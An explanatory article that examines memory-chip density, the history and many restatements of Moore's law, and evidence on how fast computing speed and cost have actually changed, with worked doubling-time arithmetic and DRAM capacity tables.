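# Memory density, Moore's law and the claim that computing capacity keeps doubling

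## Memory chips and the arithmetic of doubling

Memory density is the number of bits a chip stores on a given area of silicon. Manufacturers raised it so fast that the number of bits on a memory chip doubled every year or two for several decades. This record became the best-known evidence for the much broader belief that "computing power" doubles every year or two. Both the record and the belief are usually called Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, who forecast in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling.

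The physicist Stephen Hawking held a strong form of the belief that computing capacity keeps doubling. In *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything*, an interview for the *Daily Telegraph*, he said that computers "double their speed and memories every 18 months" and saw "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence and take over" (Highfield, 2001). Getting from memory chips to that danger takes several inferences about quantities that engineers measure separately but people tend to treat as one in everyday talk about computers.

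### Bits, dies and wafers

A bit is a piece of information with two possible values, 0 or 1. Eight bits make a byte, which is enough for one letter. In the usual code, a capital M is 01001101. Engineers write bits with a small b and bytes with a capital B, so 16 Gb (gigabits) equals 2 GB (gigabytes). For memory chips, the prefixes normally stand for powers of two. A kilobit is 2^10 (1,024) bits, a megabit is 2^20, and a gigabit is 2^30, or a little over a billion.

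Manufacturers build memory on wafers, thin discs of silicon that are now 300 millimetres across. Micron's *Introduction to Memory*, the American manufacturer's primer for new technicians and engineers, describes hundreds of memory dies on each wafer. Each die is a section of the wafer containing an array, the grid of cells that hold the bits, and a periphery of circuits that run the array and move data in and out. A diamond saw cuts the dies apart, as Crucial's *How is Memory Made?* explains, and the manufacturer discards those that do not work, wires up the rest and seals them in plastic.

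In everyday speech, "chip" can mean either the bare die or the sealed package, which may hold many dies. A 2-terabyte solid-state drive that Micron announced in 2022 contains sixteen dies of 1 terabit each. Here, a memory chip means one die, because claims about doubling otherwise go wrong. The primer's timeline of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, runs from a 64-kilobit chip in 1981 to "up to 128Gb" in 2022, which Micron labels a 2,000,000-fold increase in density. But Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that DRAM growth has slowed, and that capacity per die will take more than ten years to quadruple from the 8 gigabits of 2014, so no single die can have held 128 gigabits in 2022. The figure presumably adds up several dies in one package, in which case part of the "density increase" comes from using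 more silicon.

Even for a single die, two quantities need separate names. Bit density is the number of bits per square millimetre. Capacity per die is the total number of bits on the die, and the relation between them is

capacity per die = bit density × die area.

A manufacturer can therefore double the capacity of a chip without any progress in density, by making the die twice as large.

### DRAM, SRAM and flash

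DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) holds the programs and data that a computer is currently using. Each cell stores one bit with one transistor, which works as a switch, and one capacitor, which holds a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second (hence "dynamic"). Reading a cell also drains it and forces a rewrite. The contents vanish without power. The cell's simplicity makes DRAM dense and cheap, but the capacitor is hard to shrink because a small one holds little charge. Designers have saved area by standing it on end, and in the chips that Micron describes, it is a cylinder about 40 times as tall as it is wide.

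SRAM, or static random-access memory, needs no such rewriting while the power stays on. According to IEEE's overview *Semiconductor memory*, each cell is a loop of two inverters, typically built from six transistors. SRAM is faster than DRAM but takes up far more room per bit. Designers put it inside the processor as a cache for data the processor needs immediately. Its low density generally limits it to megabytes, while DRAM can hold gigabytes.

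Flash memory keeps its contents without power, for up to ten years in some chips, by trapping electrons in a layer surrounded by insulation. *Understanding Memory*, from the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, lists memory cards, USB drives, solid-state drives, cameras and smartphones among its uses. The common type, NAND flash, is slower than DRAM and has to erase old data before it can store new data, so it does not normally serve as main memory. A flash cell can hold more than one bit if the chip can distinguish enough levels of charge. Storing one bit takes two levels, and storing four takes sixteen. Flash can therefore fit more bits into the same area without smaller cells, so its growth rate need not match that of DRAM or SRAM.

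### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor every year. Call that factor g, so that g = 1.41 means growth of 41% a year, and let T be the doubling time in years. After T years the quantity has multiplied by g^T, which by definition equals 2. It follows that

g = 2^(1/T) and T = ln 2 / ln g,

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. Over n years the quantity multiplies by 2^(n/T). For the doubling times that come up most often in discussions of computing, the results are:

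| Doubling time | Growth factor per year | Increase per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.00 | 100% | 1,024 times |
| 18 months | 1.59 | 59% | about 100 times |
| 24 months | 1.41 | 41% | 32 times |
| 3 years | 1.26 | 26% | about 10 times |
| 10 years | 1.07 | 7% | 2 times |

Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over a given period. Doubling every two years gives a factor of 32 in a decade, while doubling every year gives 32 × 32, or 1,024. Over twenty years, the increases are about a thousandfold and a millionfold. The phrase "every year or two" is therefore less precise than it sounds, since the two rates give results that differ by a factor of about a thousand after two decades.

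In September 2001, Paton Walsh (2001) quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking in the *Observer* article *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking* as saying that "computers double their performance every month". *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) then published the wording that Hawking himself supplied, which gave the interval as 18 months. Doubling every month would multiply performance by 4,096 in a year, compared with 1.59 for doubling every 18 months.

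People familiar with compound interest often estimate a doubling time by dividing 70 by the percentage growth per year. This works well at 7%, where it gives ten years, but at the growth rates usual for chips the estimate is too short. For growth of 41% a year it gives 1.7 years instead of 2, and for growth of 100% it gives 0.7 years instead of 1.

The formula also gives a doubling time from historical data. Micron dates the 64-kilobit DRAM chip to 1981 and the 1-gigabit chip to 2002. A gigabit is 2^30 bits and 64 kilobits is 2^16, so capacity doubled 14 times in 21 years, or once every 18 months on average, exactly Hawking's figure. But the doubling time was 18 months between 1981 and 1987, 15 months between 1987 and 1992, and 20 months between 1992 and 2002. A doubling time computed from two dates depends on which two chips one picks, and it does not show whether growth was steady in between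 or had nearly stopped by the end.

### Straight lines on logarithmic plots

A graph of the whole series shows what an average hides, if it has the right vertical axis. On an ordinary linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts: the step from 0 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 200. On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. Suppose that a quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every T years. After t years it is N = N₀ × 2^(t/T), and taking logarithms to base 10 gives

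log N = log N₀ + (0.301 / T) × t.

This is the equation of a straight line with slope 0.301/T. A straight line on a logarithmic plot therefore means constant percentage growth, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Where the line flattens, percentage growth is slowing, even if the quantity still increases by a larger amount each year than the year before.

Linear plots of the same data mislead in two ways. On a linear graph of DRAM capacity 20 centimetres high, with the gigabit chip of 2002 at the top, the megabit chip of 1987 is a fifth of a millimetre from the bottom and the 16-megabit chip of 1992 is about 3 millimetres from it. Capacity seems to stay flat for a decade and then explode, although the doubling time hardly changed. The date of the apparent explosion also depends on when the graph is drawn. If growth had continued at the same rate, a graph drawn ten years later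 would have shown the explosion ten years later.

More seriously, a linear plot can make a slowdown look like a boom. A quantity that doubles every year for ten years and then every three years for the next nine rises from 1 to 1,024 and then to 8,192. On a linear graph, the ten years of fast growth fill the bottom eighth of the page and the slower years fill the rest. A logarithmic graph shows an obvious kink at year ten, where annual growth falls from 100% to 26%.

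Psychologists have tested how people read linear and logarithmic graphs, mostly with epidemic curves during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary outbreak and asked for the number of cases on day 30. The volunteers underestimated most when the axis was linear and tall enough to fit a much larger outbreak, and they did better with logarithmic axes. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, found that each scale has its own typical error. With a logarithmic plot, 96% of students correctly judged which of two countries a third would come to resemble, compared with 60% with a linear plot. When students had to read a value off the graph, 42% were right with the logarithmic plot and 86% with the linear one. Many read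 the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic axis as 500, when it is about 300.

The evidence on forecasting is mixed. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, an experiment with about 2,000 people, those who saw linear graphs made better predictions, while those who saw logarithmic graphs guessed too high. Students in the study by Melnik-Leroy and colleagues also guessed too high from the logarithmic plot when they had to name a number. Hutzler and colleagues had briefed their volunteers on logarithmic scales beforehand, which may explain part of the difference. The logarithmic plot is still the right choice for judging whether growth has been steady, but an untrained reader who extends its line into the future may well overshoot even if the trend continues.

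### From bits to intelligence in five steps

Published versions of the popular claim usually include only some of its steps. Micron describes the first step, in which smaller features on each die allow higher density, more bits per wafer and a lower cost per bit. Intel's *Understanding Moore's Law* describes computing itself as rising in power and falling in relative cost "at an exponential pace". A college textbook, Chemeketa Community College's *Moore's Law*, has a table in which the "computing power in chips" doubles every 1.5 years and reaches 1,024 times its starting level after 15. The last step appears in the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, where Hawking cites Moore's law for the doubling of speed and memory and continues: "The risk is that computers develop intelligence and take over."

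1. The number of bits per area of silicon doubles at a regular interval.
2. So the memory on each chip doubles at that interval.
3. So the price per bit halves.
4. So computing capacity doubles.
5. So the capability of machines grows at the same pace.

Each step in this argument depends on a premise that usually goes unstated. Memory per chip grows as fast as bits per area only if dies stay the same size. The price per bit halves only if a die with twice the bits costs no more to make and sellers pass on the saving. Cheaper memory doubles computing capacity only if processors and their connections to memory improve as fast as the memory does, because more memory does not by itself make calculation faster.

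Drawing conclusions about capability requires the strongest premise, that what machines can do rises in proportion to the computing behind them. If each doubling of computing instead added a fixed amount to some measure of skill, skill would grow only linearly while computing grew exponentially.

Each step can therefore fail even if the one before it holds, and the following sections test them in turn. The conclusion can still be true if a step fails. Prices can fall because factories waste fewer dies, and machines can become more capable because programmers find better methods for the same hardware. If the conclusion holds for such reasons, the doubling of memory density is no longer evidence for it, and the growth of computing capacity has to be measured directly.

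## What Moore forecast and how it became a claim about computing power

Gordon Moore's original forecast was about the cheapest way to make an electronic circuit and had almost nothing to do with the speed of computers. In 1965 he directed the research laboratories of Fairchild Semiconductor. The integrated circuit, which combines many components on one piece of silicon, was only a few years old and too expensive for most buyers outside the armed forces. Many engineers preferred to wire separate transistors together themselves. The magazine *Electronics* asked Moore to predict the next ten years of the components business, and he wanted to persuade its readers that integration would make electronics cheap. Four decades later, in *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) still held that his law "is really about economics".

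### The cheapest component

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, begins with the cost per component, meaning a transistor, resistor, diode or capacitor. In simple circuits this cost falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of components, because the same piece of silicon in the same package holds more of them. Beyond a certain number the cost per component rises again, because one defect can ruin a whole chip, so chips with more components have a lower yield (the share of finished chips that work).

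Moore drew the resulting U-shaped curves without giving a formula, but a simple model reproduces their shape. Suppose that a die costs C to make however many components it has, and that fatal defects strike at random, one for every m components on average. The yield of a die with n components is then e^(−n/m), and

cost per working component = C / (n × e^(−n/m)).

This cost is lowest when n = m. If better manufacturing halves the defect rate, m doubles. The chip with the lowest cost per component then has twice as many components, and each costs half as much.

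Moore estimated that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components. He expected that number to reach 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component. He wrote that the number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason why it would not keep doing so for at least ten more years. At that rate, it would reach 65,000 in 1975. That figure comes from starting with a single transistor in 1959 and doubling 16 times, which gives 65,536. The last point on his graph was a device with about 60 components that Fairchild had in the laboratory but had not yet put on sale.

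Moore argued that the industry could build a chip with 65,000 components using techniques it already had. Manufacturers could then place transistors on a grid two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch, so the chip's components would take up about a quarter of a square inch. Improving yields, he wrote, required "only the engineering effort". But he allowed that large systems might be cheaper to build from smaller chips.

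In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi, a researcher at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that Moore made one argument from cost curves and another from the chips that existed, then treated them as the same. The minimum on the cost curves moved from about 10 components in 1962 to about 50 in 1965, doubling every 15 or 16 months. Extending that rate to 1975 gives roughly 11,000 components, whereas the yearly doubling and the resulting 65,000 come from the graph of actual chips. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Moore explained that he had used one as a stand-in for the other because costs climb so steeply past the minimum that the most complex chip on the market cannot be much more complex than the cheapest one.

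### The revision of 1975

Moore (1975), by then at Intel, returned to his forecast in the conference talk *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. He reported that complexity had doubled about every year, and he split the growth into three factors. The doublings in the last column follow from his numbers.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger dies | about 20 | 4.3 |
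| Finer lines and spacing | about 32 | 5.0 |
| "Circuit and device cleverness" | about 100 | 6.6 |
| All three multiplied | about 64,000 | 16.0 |

Halving both the width of the lines and the space between them fits four times as many components into the same area. Line widths had shrunk from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Cleverness mostly meant removing wasted space. Early chips used much of their surface for wiring and barriers between components, and designers had learned to recover that space.

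Because the factors multiply, their shares have to be compared in doublings. Cleverness accounts for 6.6 of the 16 doublings, or 42%. Later accounts often get this share wrong. Tuomi attributes two-thirds of the growth to cleverness, while Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, attributes more than two-thirds to larger dies and finer lines. The table also separates the number of components from their density. Without the larger dies, density grew about 3,200-fold over the 16 years, so it doubled only about every 16 months even in the law's fastest period.

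Moore expected the gains from packing components more cleverly to run out. His most recent data point was a charge-coupled device, or CCD, a memory chip that passes packets of charge from one cell to the next. Its cells lay almost edge to edge, and he thought better packing could gain at most another factor of four. Further growth would have to come from larger dies and finer lines, which together had produced a 640-fold increase in components per chip in 16 years, or a doubling every 21 months. Moore forecast that growth would slow to about one doubling every two years by 1980.

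Instead, the change came immediately. Moore later attributed his error to knowing that Intel was developing CCD memories of 64 and 256 kilobits, which would have kept the industry on the old curve for a few more years. But particles from the packaging material corrupted stored bits, CCDs were especially sensitive to them, and the larger memories never reached the market. In 1995, Moore found that the industry had followed the combined trend of die size and line width more closely than his rounded figure of two years.

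Tuomi's main complaint about the 1975 talk is that its last data point, a CCD that stored 16,384 bits, doesn't match Moore's three factors, which multiply to 64,000. Tuomi calls this a "logical hat-trick", since no chip with 64,000 components existed and the factor of 100 for cleverness was whatever Moore needed to reach that number. He is right about the arithmetic. Moore had broken down the increase that yearly doubling *should* have produced, and the real chip fell short of it. Moore later said he had counted two components for each bit, which gives the chip about 32,000 components and lowers the factor for cleverness from 100 to about 50.

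Even so, the ten-year forecast was good, missing by only one or two doublings. The count rose from one component in 1959 to 32,768 in 1975, which is 15 doublings in 16 years, or one every 12.8 months. Counting a single component per bit gives 14 doublings, or one every 13.7 months.

Tuomi's more serious point is that Moore had switched from the chip with the cheapest components, the subject of the 1965 article, to the most complex chip anyone sold. Intel withdrew that chip, a CCD, within months of the 1975 talk, so it was probably never the cheapest way to buy a bit. Intel's 8080 processor, from the same period, had 4,500 transistors, which gives a doubling time of 16 months from 1959 to 1975. In a 1979 paper that Tuomi discusses, Moore openly presented the curve as a limit on what manufacturers could achieve. Most of the Intel chips he plotted from 1977 and 1978 fell short of it by a factor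 of ten to a thousand.

### Why memory chips fitted the trend

Moore's 1979 paper also explains which chips came close to the limit. In the late 1960s the industry could make chips that were more complex than it knew how to use. A complicated logic circuit needed more outside connections than a package could provide, and it usually suited only one customer. Moore remembered discussions about how to design and test several hundred new types of chip every week, in batches of perhaps 10 to 100. Manufacturing costs hardly depended on complexity, but design costs did, and they were rising.

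Memory avoided both difficulties. Designers draw one cell and repeat it thousands of times. Any computer maker can use the same chip, so the manufacturer spreads the cost of the design over very large volumes. Mollick adds that demand for DRAM seemed almost unlimited and that the chips' regular layout let manufacturers try out their most advanced processes on them. Processors were harder to design, and their transistors were rarely packed as tightly. By the early 1980s engineers had largely dropped processors from graphs of Moore's law, and many understood the law as a rule about DRAM.

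So the best evidence for the trend came from DRAM, which people had picked because it showed the trend best. DRAM's growth was real, but it did not show that other chips were improving as fast. Some histories also use the mix of chips to explain why Moore's 1975 forecast was slower. Computer History Museum's *1965* links that forecast to newer data that included more processors, which were less dense than memories. In the talk itself, Moore's only stated reason is that the gains from clever design were running out.

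### Eighteen months

The most widely quoted version of the law has a doubling time of 18 months, which Moore disowned. "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years," he told an interviewer in 2000, as quoted by Tuomi. That is true of his forecasts, but not of everything he said. In a 1997 speech he expected the *performance* of Intel's processors to double every 18 to 24 months. And in Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, an interview about the number of transistors, he said, "For a while we were doubling every 18 months."

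Moore traced the figure to a colleague at Intel, usually identified as the executive David House, who had combined the two-year doubling of transistors with the rise in clock frequency, the number of steps a processor takes per second. If performance is proportional to the number of transistors times the clock frequency, the growth rates combine as

1/T(performance) = 1/T(transistors) + 1/T(clock).

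With transistors doubling every two years, performance doubles every 18 months if the clock frequency doubles every six years.

Tuomi rejects this explanation because he says clock frequencies rose too slowly before the 1990s, but his own figures contradict this. He reports that the clock speed of desktop computers grew about fourfold in their first decade, which was more than enough. If the number of transistors doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in a decade, and 32 × 4 = 128, which is seven doublings in ten years, or one every 17 months.

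The weak part of the calculation is the assumption that performance equals transistors times clock frequency. Doubling the number of transistors does not double the work a chip does, because designers may use the extra ones for memory, for rarely used functions or for keeping the rest of the chip supplied with data. In Tuomi's data on Intel processors, discussed below, measured speeds rose about tenfold per decade in the 1970s and 1980s, far less than 128-fold.

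### From components to the price of computing

People came to apply the 18-month figure to several quantities other than Moore's component count. Tuomi distinguishes three of these extensions and names a well-known person who made each one. Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, applied the figure to the processing power on a chip. Al Gore, as US vice president, applied it to computing power in general. The economist Robert Gordon said the price of computing power was falling by half every 18 months.

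None of the three claims follows from counting components. Processing power also depends on the processor's design. Computing power also depends on software and on the links to memory and other devices, which may be ten times slower than links inside the processor. Tuomi accepts that any of the claims could still be true.

Journalists generally skipped the intermediate steps. eWeek's *Gordon Moore Reflects on Chips, Cubicles and Fishing* credits Moore with the idea, published in 1965, that "computer processing power will double every 18 months". Chris Taylor, introducing an interview with Moore in *Time*, writes that Moore revised the yearly doubling to "every 18 to 24 months". Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* gives the inference in a parenthesis, describing chips as doubling in circuit density "(and thus in their potential computational power)".

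Scholars have also misstated Moore's forecast. The economist William Nordhaus, whose measurements of computing costs are the best long series available, attributes to Moore a forecast about transistors per square inch and an 18-month doubling. Mollick opens his history with a law about the speed of computers "as measured by the number of transistors", although his article explains how that confusion arose. In Mollick's account, the law seems accurate because people kept rewriting it. When the industry changed, they replaced a version that no longer applied with one that did, and kept the name. Moore was relaxed about this. By 1995, he said, the term covered almost anything in the semiconductor industry that gave a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

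### Why smaller transistors were also faster

The inference from density to speed had a sound physical basis for about thirty years. Moore noted in one sentence of the 1965 article that shrinking a circuit's dimensions makes it possible to run the circuit faster "for the same power per unit area". In 1974 Robert Dennard, the IBM engineer who had invented the one-transistor DRAM cell, and his colleagues worked out the rules, which engineers now call Dennard scaling.

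A transistor switches when charge builds up on its gate, the electrode that controls it. A smaller gate needs less charge, and the current has a shorter distance to travel, so the transistor switches faster. Dennard's rule was to divide every dimension and the supply voltage by the same factor k. The power a transistor uses for switching is roughly its capacitance times the square of the voltage times the clock frequency. The table compares Dennard's rule with what happens if the voltage stays the same.

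| Quantity | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage | 1/k | 1 |
| Clock frequency | k | k |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 |
| Transistors per unit area | k² | k² |
| Power per unit area | 1 | k² |

With k = 1.41, density doubles. Under Dennard's rule, the chip has twice as many transistors per square millimetre, each running 41% faster, and gives off no more heat than before. As Moore put it in 1995, "By making things smaller, everything gets better simultaneously." If the voltage does not fall, the same step doubles the heat from every square millimetre. If the clock frequency also stays constant, the heat still rises by 41%.

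Voltages stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor designed to switch at a lower voltage turns off less completely, and its leakage grows roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt by which the switching voltage is reduced. Electrons also leaked through the insulation beneath the gate, which was only 1.2 nanometres thick, or a few molecules, in the chips Intel was making when Moore wrote his 2006 chapter. Intel was testing a new material that cut this second kind of leakage more than a hundredfold, but it could not restore the steady fall in voltage.

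Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, date the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004. Clock frequencies stalled soon afterwards. Transistors kept shrinking, so manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Coyle and Hampton compare two kinds of score from SPEC, an industry body that times processors on real programs. Scores for finishing a single task improved more slowly from about 2005, but scores for the number of tasks finished in a given time kept their earlier pace until about 2015, because separate cores can work on separate tasks. Both kinds of score improved more slowly than a doubling every two years in every period since the late 1990s.

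### Tuomi's tests of the law

Tuomi wrote before this break, when the 18-month law was at its most popular, and he tested each version of it against the data. He first plotted the transistor counts of every Intel processor up to the Pentium III. The fitted doubling time was about 22 months for the first decade of processors, about 33 months after the 80386 appeared, and about 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families.

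He also gives a simpler test that anyone can repeat. Intel's first processor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,250 transistors by the count he uses. Over the 29 years to 2000, the two popular doubling times lead to very different chips:

| Assumed doubling time | Doublings | Transistors in 2000 | Compared with the actual 42 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 19.3 | 1.49 billion | 35 times as many |
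| 24 months | 14.5 | 52 million | 24% more |

The Pentium 4 had the 42 million transistors, and a doubling time of 24.5 months gives exactly that number. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* uses almost the same two endpoints and gives growth of "34 percent per year", which looks slower because it is a continuous rate, a form economists often use. The doubling time for a continuous rate r is 0.693/r years, and a continuous 34% equals ordinary growth of 40% a year.

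Tuomi's example therefore refutes the 18-month version but comes close to confirming Moore's own forecast of 1975. His verdict that the law "never was valid" goes too far, though he does establish that the path between the endpoints was irregular. Projecting a two-year doubling time gives about two and a half times as many transistors as the Pentium II had in 1997. That gap nearly closed in the next three years, largely because Intel moved cache memory onto the processor die. Cache makes up most of the Pentium 4's transistors.

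Tuomi measured processing speed using Intel's ratings in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), which run from 1971 to 1995. They rose about tenfold in each of the first two decades, a doubling time of a little over three years. The measure is crude because one instruction may handle four bits or thirty-two, so a count of instructions can miss much of the improvement. The fit also gives equal weight to every version Intel sold, including those built for low cost or long battery life, and the fastest chips of each year may well have improved more quickly. But no plausible correction gives a steady doubling every 18 months, especially since the ratings did not increase for about three and a half years after 1982.

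Computer prices are hard to compare over time because a computer bought in 1999 is a different product from one bought in 1976. The median price of a desktop computer in the United States roughly doubled between 1976 and 1990 and was back near its 1978 level by 1999. Economists correct for quality by estimating what buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or clock speed, and then calculating how the price of a fixed set of features changed. By the early 1990s, such studies had mostly found adjusted prices falling by 20 to 30% a year. Tuomi converts these rates into halving times of 45 and 32 months and concludes that the claim about prices has no basis.

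The conversion is wrong. A price that falls by a fraction d each year halves in ln 2 / −ln(1 − d) years. Tuomi seems to have used the formula for *growth* at the same percentage, which makes every halving time too long:

| Quality-adjusted price of computers | Fall per year | Tuomi's halving time | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early studies, slow end | 20% | 45 months | 37 months |
| Early studies, fast end | 30% | 32 months | 23 months |
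| Desktops, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Desktops, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Desktops, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |

Prices must fall by 37% a year to halve every 18 months. They fell more slowly than that in the 1970s and 1980s, so his answer for those decades still holds after the correction. His answer for the late 1990s does not hold on the estimates he cites, because desktop computers were getting cheaper faster than the popular law required. Another estimate he quotes puts the fall from 1995 to 2000 at only 17% a year, so the result depends heavily on how economists adjust for quality. He was right that the figures did not show a constant rate.

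### Kurzweil's reply and the cost of a computation

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who bases forecasts of machine intelligence on such trends, replied to Tuomi in a 2003 essay, *Exponential Growth an Illusion?*. He argued that growth was still exponential even if people disagreed about the doubling time. In his view, the important quantity was the amount of calculation a dollar buys, whatever the technology, and this had been rising since before the first chip.

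Kurzweil's first point has some force, since even a doubling every 54 months multiplies a quantity by a hundred in thirty years. But a doubling time that lengthens from 22 to 33 to 54 months means growth is slowing. Strictly exponential growth has a constant rate, and a forecaster who extends the curve for decades needs that rate to hold. Kurzweil had much better evidence for his second point, and the strongest evidence came four years later from an economist with no stake in the dispute.

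Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, measured how many standard computations a machine performs per second and what each one costs, using manual calculation as the unit. His data cover 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. He used addition and multiplication times for the early machines and benchmark programs for later ones, then linked the measures into a chained index. As a check, he had a modern personal computer do a very long series of simple sums. In this test it was 470 billion times as fast as manual calculation, close to the index's figure of 410 billion.

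Between 1850 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Almost all of that decline came after a sharp break in the trend around 1944. From 1945 to 1980 the cost fell at a continuous rate of 37% a year, halving every 22 months. After 1980 it fell at 64% a year, halving every 13 months. So for the last quarter of the twentieth century, the popular claim about the price of computing understated how fast it fell, if price means what a buyer pays for raw calculation.

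Nordhaus and the studies that Tuomi cites get such different results partly because they measure different goods. Buyers pay for a whole computer, and calculation is a shrinking part of it. In late 2005 a Dell desktop sold for $809 and its processor for $218. The rest of the price covered things such as disks, software and assembly, which were getting cheaper more slowly. Price indexes also tend to be based on a computer's parts instead of how fast it works. Nordhaus's series is also limited, because it leaves out software and networks, and no benchmark weights its tasks by their importance to users. When he ran two popular benchmarks on the same 30 machines, one showed performance per dollar improving by 24% a year and the other by 38%.

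His figures also show that the cost of computing fell more quickly than computers' speed rose. Between the 1960s and the early 2000s, the median machine in his data became nearly 300,000 times faster, which is a doubling roughly every 25 months. The cost per computation halved about every 16 months over the same period, because the typical machine also became far cheaper. On these figures, it was much more accurate to say that computing halves in price every 18 months than that computers double in speed every 18 months.

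The cost of computing and the density of chips have been connected for much of their history, but it is hard to explain the whole series by density alone. From 1945 to 1955, before there were chips, the cost of a computation fell at a continuous rate of 45% a year, halving about every 18 months. Computers ran on relays and vacuum tubes, and the gains came from new kinds of machine. The slowest stretch since the war came between 1975 and 1985, when the cost took more than three years to halve even though chips were improving fast. Nordhaus could not account for that slowdown.

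Coyle and Hampton continued the measurements to 2022, using the prices of processors instead of complete computers. They report logarithmic rates to base 10, which look much smaller than ordinary percentages. Converted to the same terms, the two studies give:

| Period | What the study priced | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1980 | Whole computers (Nordhaus) | 31% | 22 months |
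| 1980–2006 | Whole computers (Nordhaus) | 47% | 13 months |
| 2000–2005 | Processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 36% | 19 months |
| 2005–2015 | Processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 19% | 40 months |
| 2015–2022 | Processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 3% | about 21 years |

The last row averages four scores with different trends. After 2015, the cost still fell by 9 to 11% a year when measured by the number of tasks completed, but it rose for single tasks that use decimal arithmetic, perhaps because of demand from scientific computing and AI. Graphics processors, which do many calculations side by side, kept getting cheaper by about 17% a year. So Kurzweil was right about the period he and Tuomi disputed, at least for the cost of calculation. Tuomi's warning against treating the rate as a law fits what happened to ordinary processors afterwards.

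### Which chip, and from which date

Part of the disagreement about doubling times comes from how people choose which chips to plot, and graphs of Moore's law seldom explain that choice. In June 1998 Intel released a version of its Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors. A couple of months later it released another with the same clock speed and 19 million transistors, because it had added cache memory to the die. A graph of both chips shows the count more than doubling in that time, even though Intel could not yet make transistors any smaller. A graph that begins with simple processors and ends with processors full of memory mixes a change in design with progress in manufacturing.

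The date matters just as much, because a chip stays on the market for about a decade and its price changes enormously in that time. Tuomi gives the example of the 16-kilobit DRAM. It became available in 1976, but judging by the number shipped, which is a better guide to when it was cheapest to make, it might belong in 1983. The 1-gigabit DRAM has a similar spread: manufacturers demonstrated it in 1997, introduced it in 1999 and expected to make it in volume in 2003. A gigabit is 16 doublings from 16 kilobits. The same two chips therefore produce quite different doubling times:

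| Date for the 16-kilobit chip | Date for the 1-gigabit chip | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1976, first available | 1999, introduced | 17 months |
| 1983, large shipments | 2003, expected volume production | 15 months |
| 1976, first available | 2003, expected volume production | 20 months |
| 1983, large shipments | 1997, demonstrated | 10.5 months |

Using the same kind of date for both chips gives a doubling time of between 15 and 17 months. Mixing kinds of date gives anything from under 11 months to 20, a range wide enough to support almost any version of the law. Moore's 1965 forecast was stricter on this point than most later versions, because he specified both which chip to count, the one with the cheapest components, and the year in which that would be true of it.

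## Bits per chip and bits per area in DRAM

For about thirty years, DRAM capacity per die doubled at roughly the rate given in popular accounts of Moore's law. Intel released a 1-kilobit DRAM in 1971, according to a history of Japanese memory makers in SEAJ Journal (2012), and Micron dates the 1-gigabit chip to 2002. Capacity therefore doubled 20 times in 31 years, or once every 18.6 months. It has doubled five times in the 24 years since, to 32 gigabits on the largest dies of 2026. At the old pace, those dies would hold about 45 terabits. Hawking said in 2001 that memories double every 18 months, about a year before that trend ended.

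### Capacity per die since 1971

The table's dates from 1981 to 2002 come from Micron. The date for the 16-kilobit chip is the year Tuomi says it first became available, and the 2014 date for the 8-gigabit die comes from Ma and Patterson. The last row has a range of dates because it draws on two sources. TechInsights' *ISSCC 2024* lists a 32-gigabit die that Samsung presented in February 2024 at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), where chip makers show new designs. Ma and Patterson give 32 gigabits as the maximum for dies in the generation of HBM introduced in 2026.

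| Capacity per die | Year | Doubling time since the row above | Growth per year | Time to quadruple at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobit | 1971 | – | – | – |
| 16 kilobits | 1976 | 15 months | 74% | 2.5 years |
| 64 kilobits | 1981 | 30 months | 32% | 5 years |
| 1 megabit | 1987 | 18 months | 59% | 3 years |
| 16 megabits | 1992 | 15 months | 74% | 2.5 years |
| 1 gigabit | 2002 | 20 months | 52% | 3.3 years |
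| 8 gigabits | 2014 | 4 years | 19% | 8 years |
| 32 gigabits | 2024–2026 | 5 to 6 years | 12–15% | 10 to 12 years |

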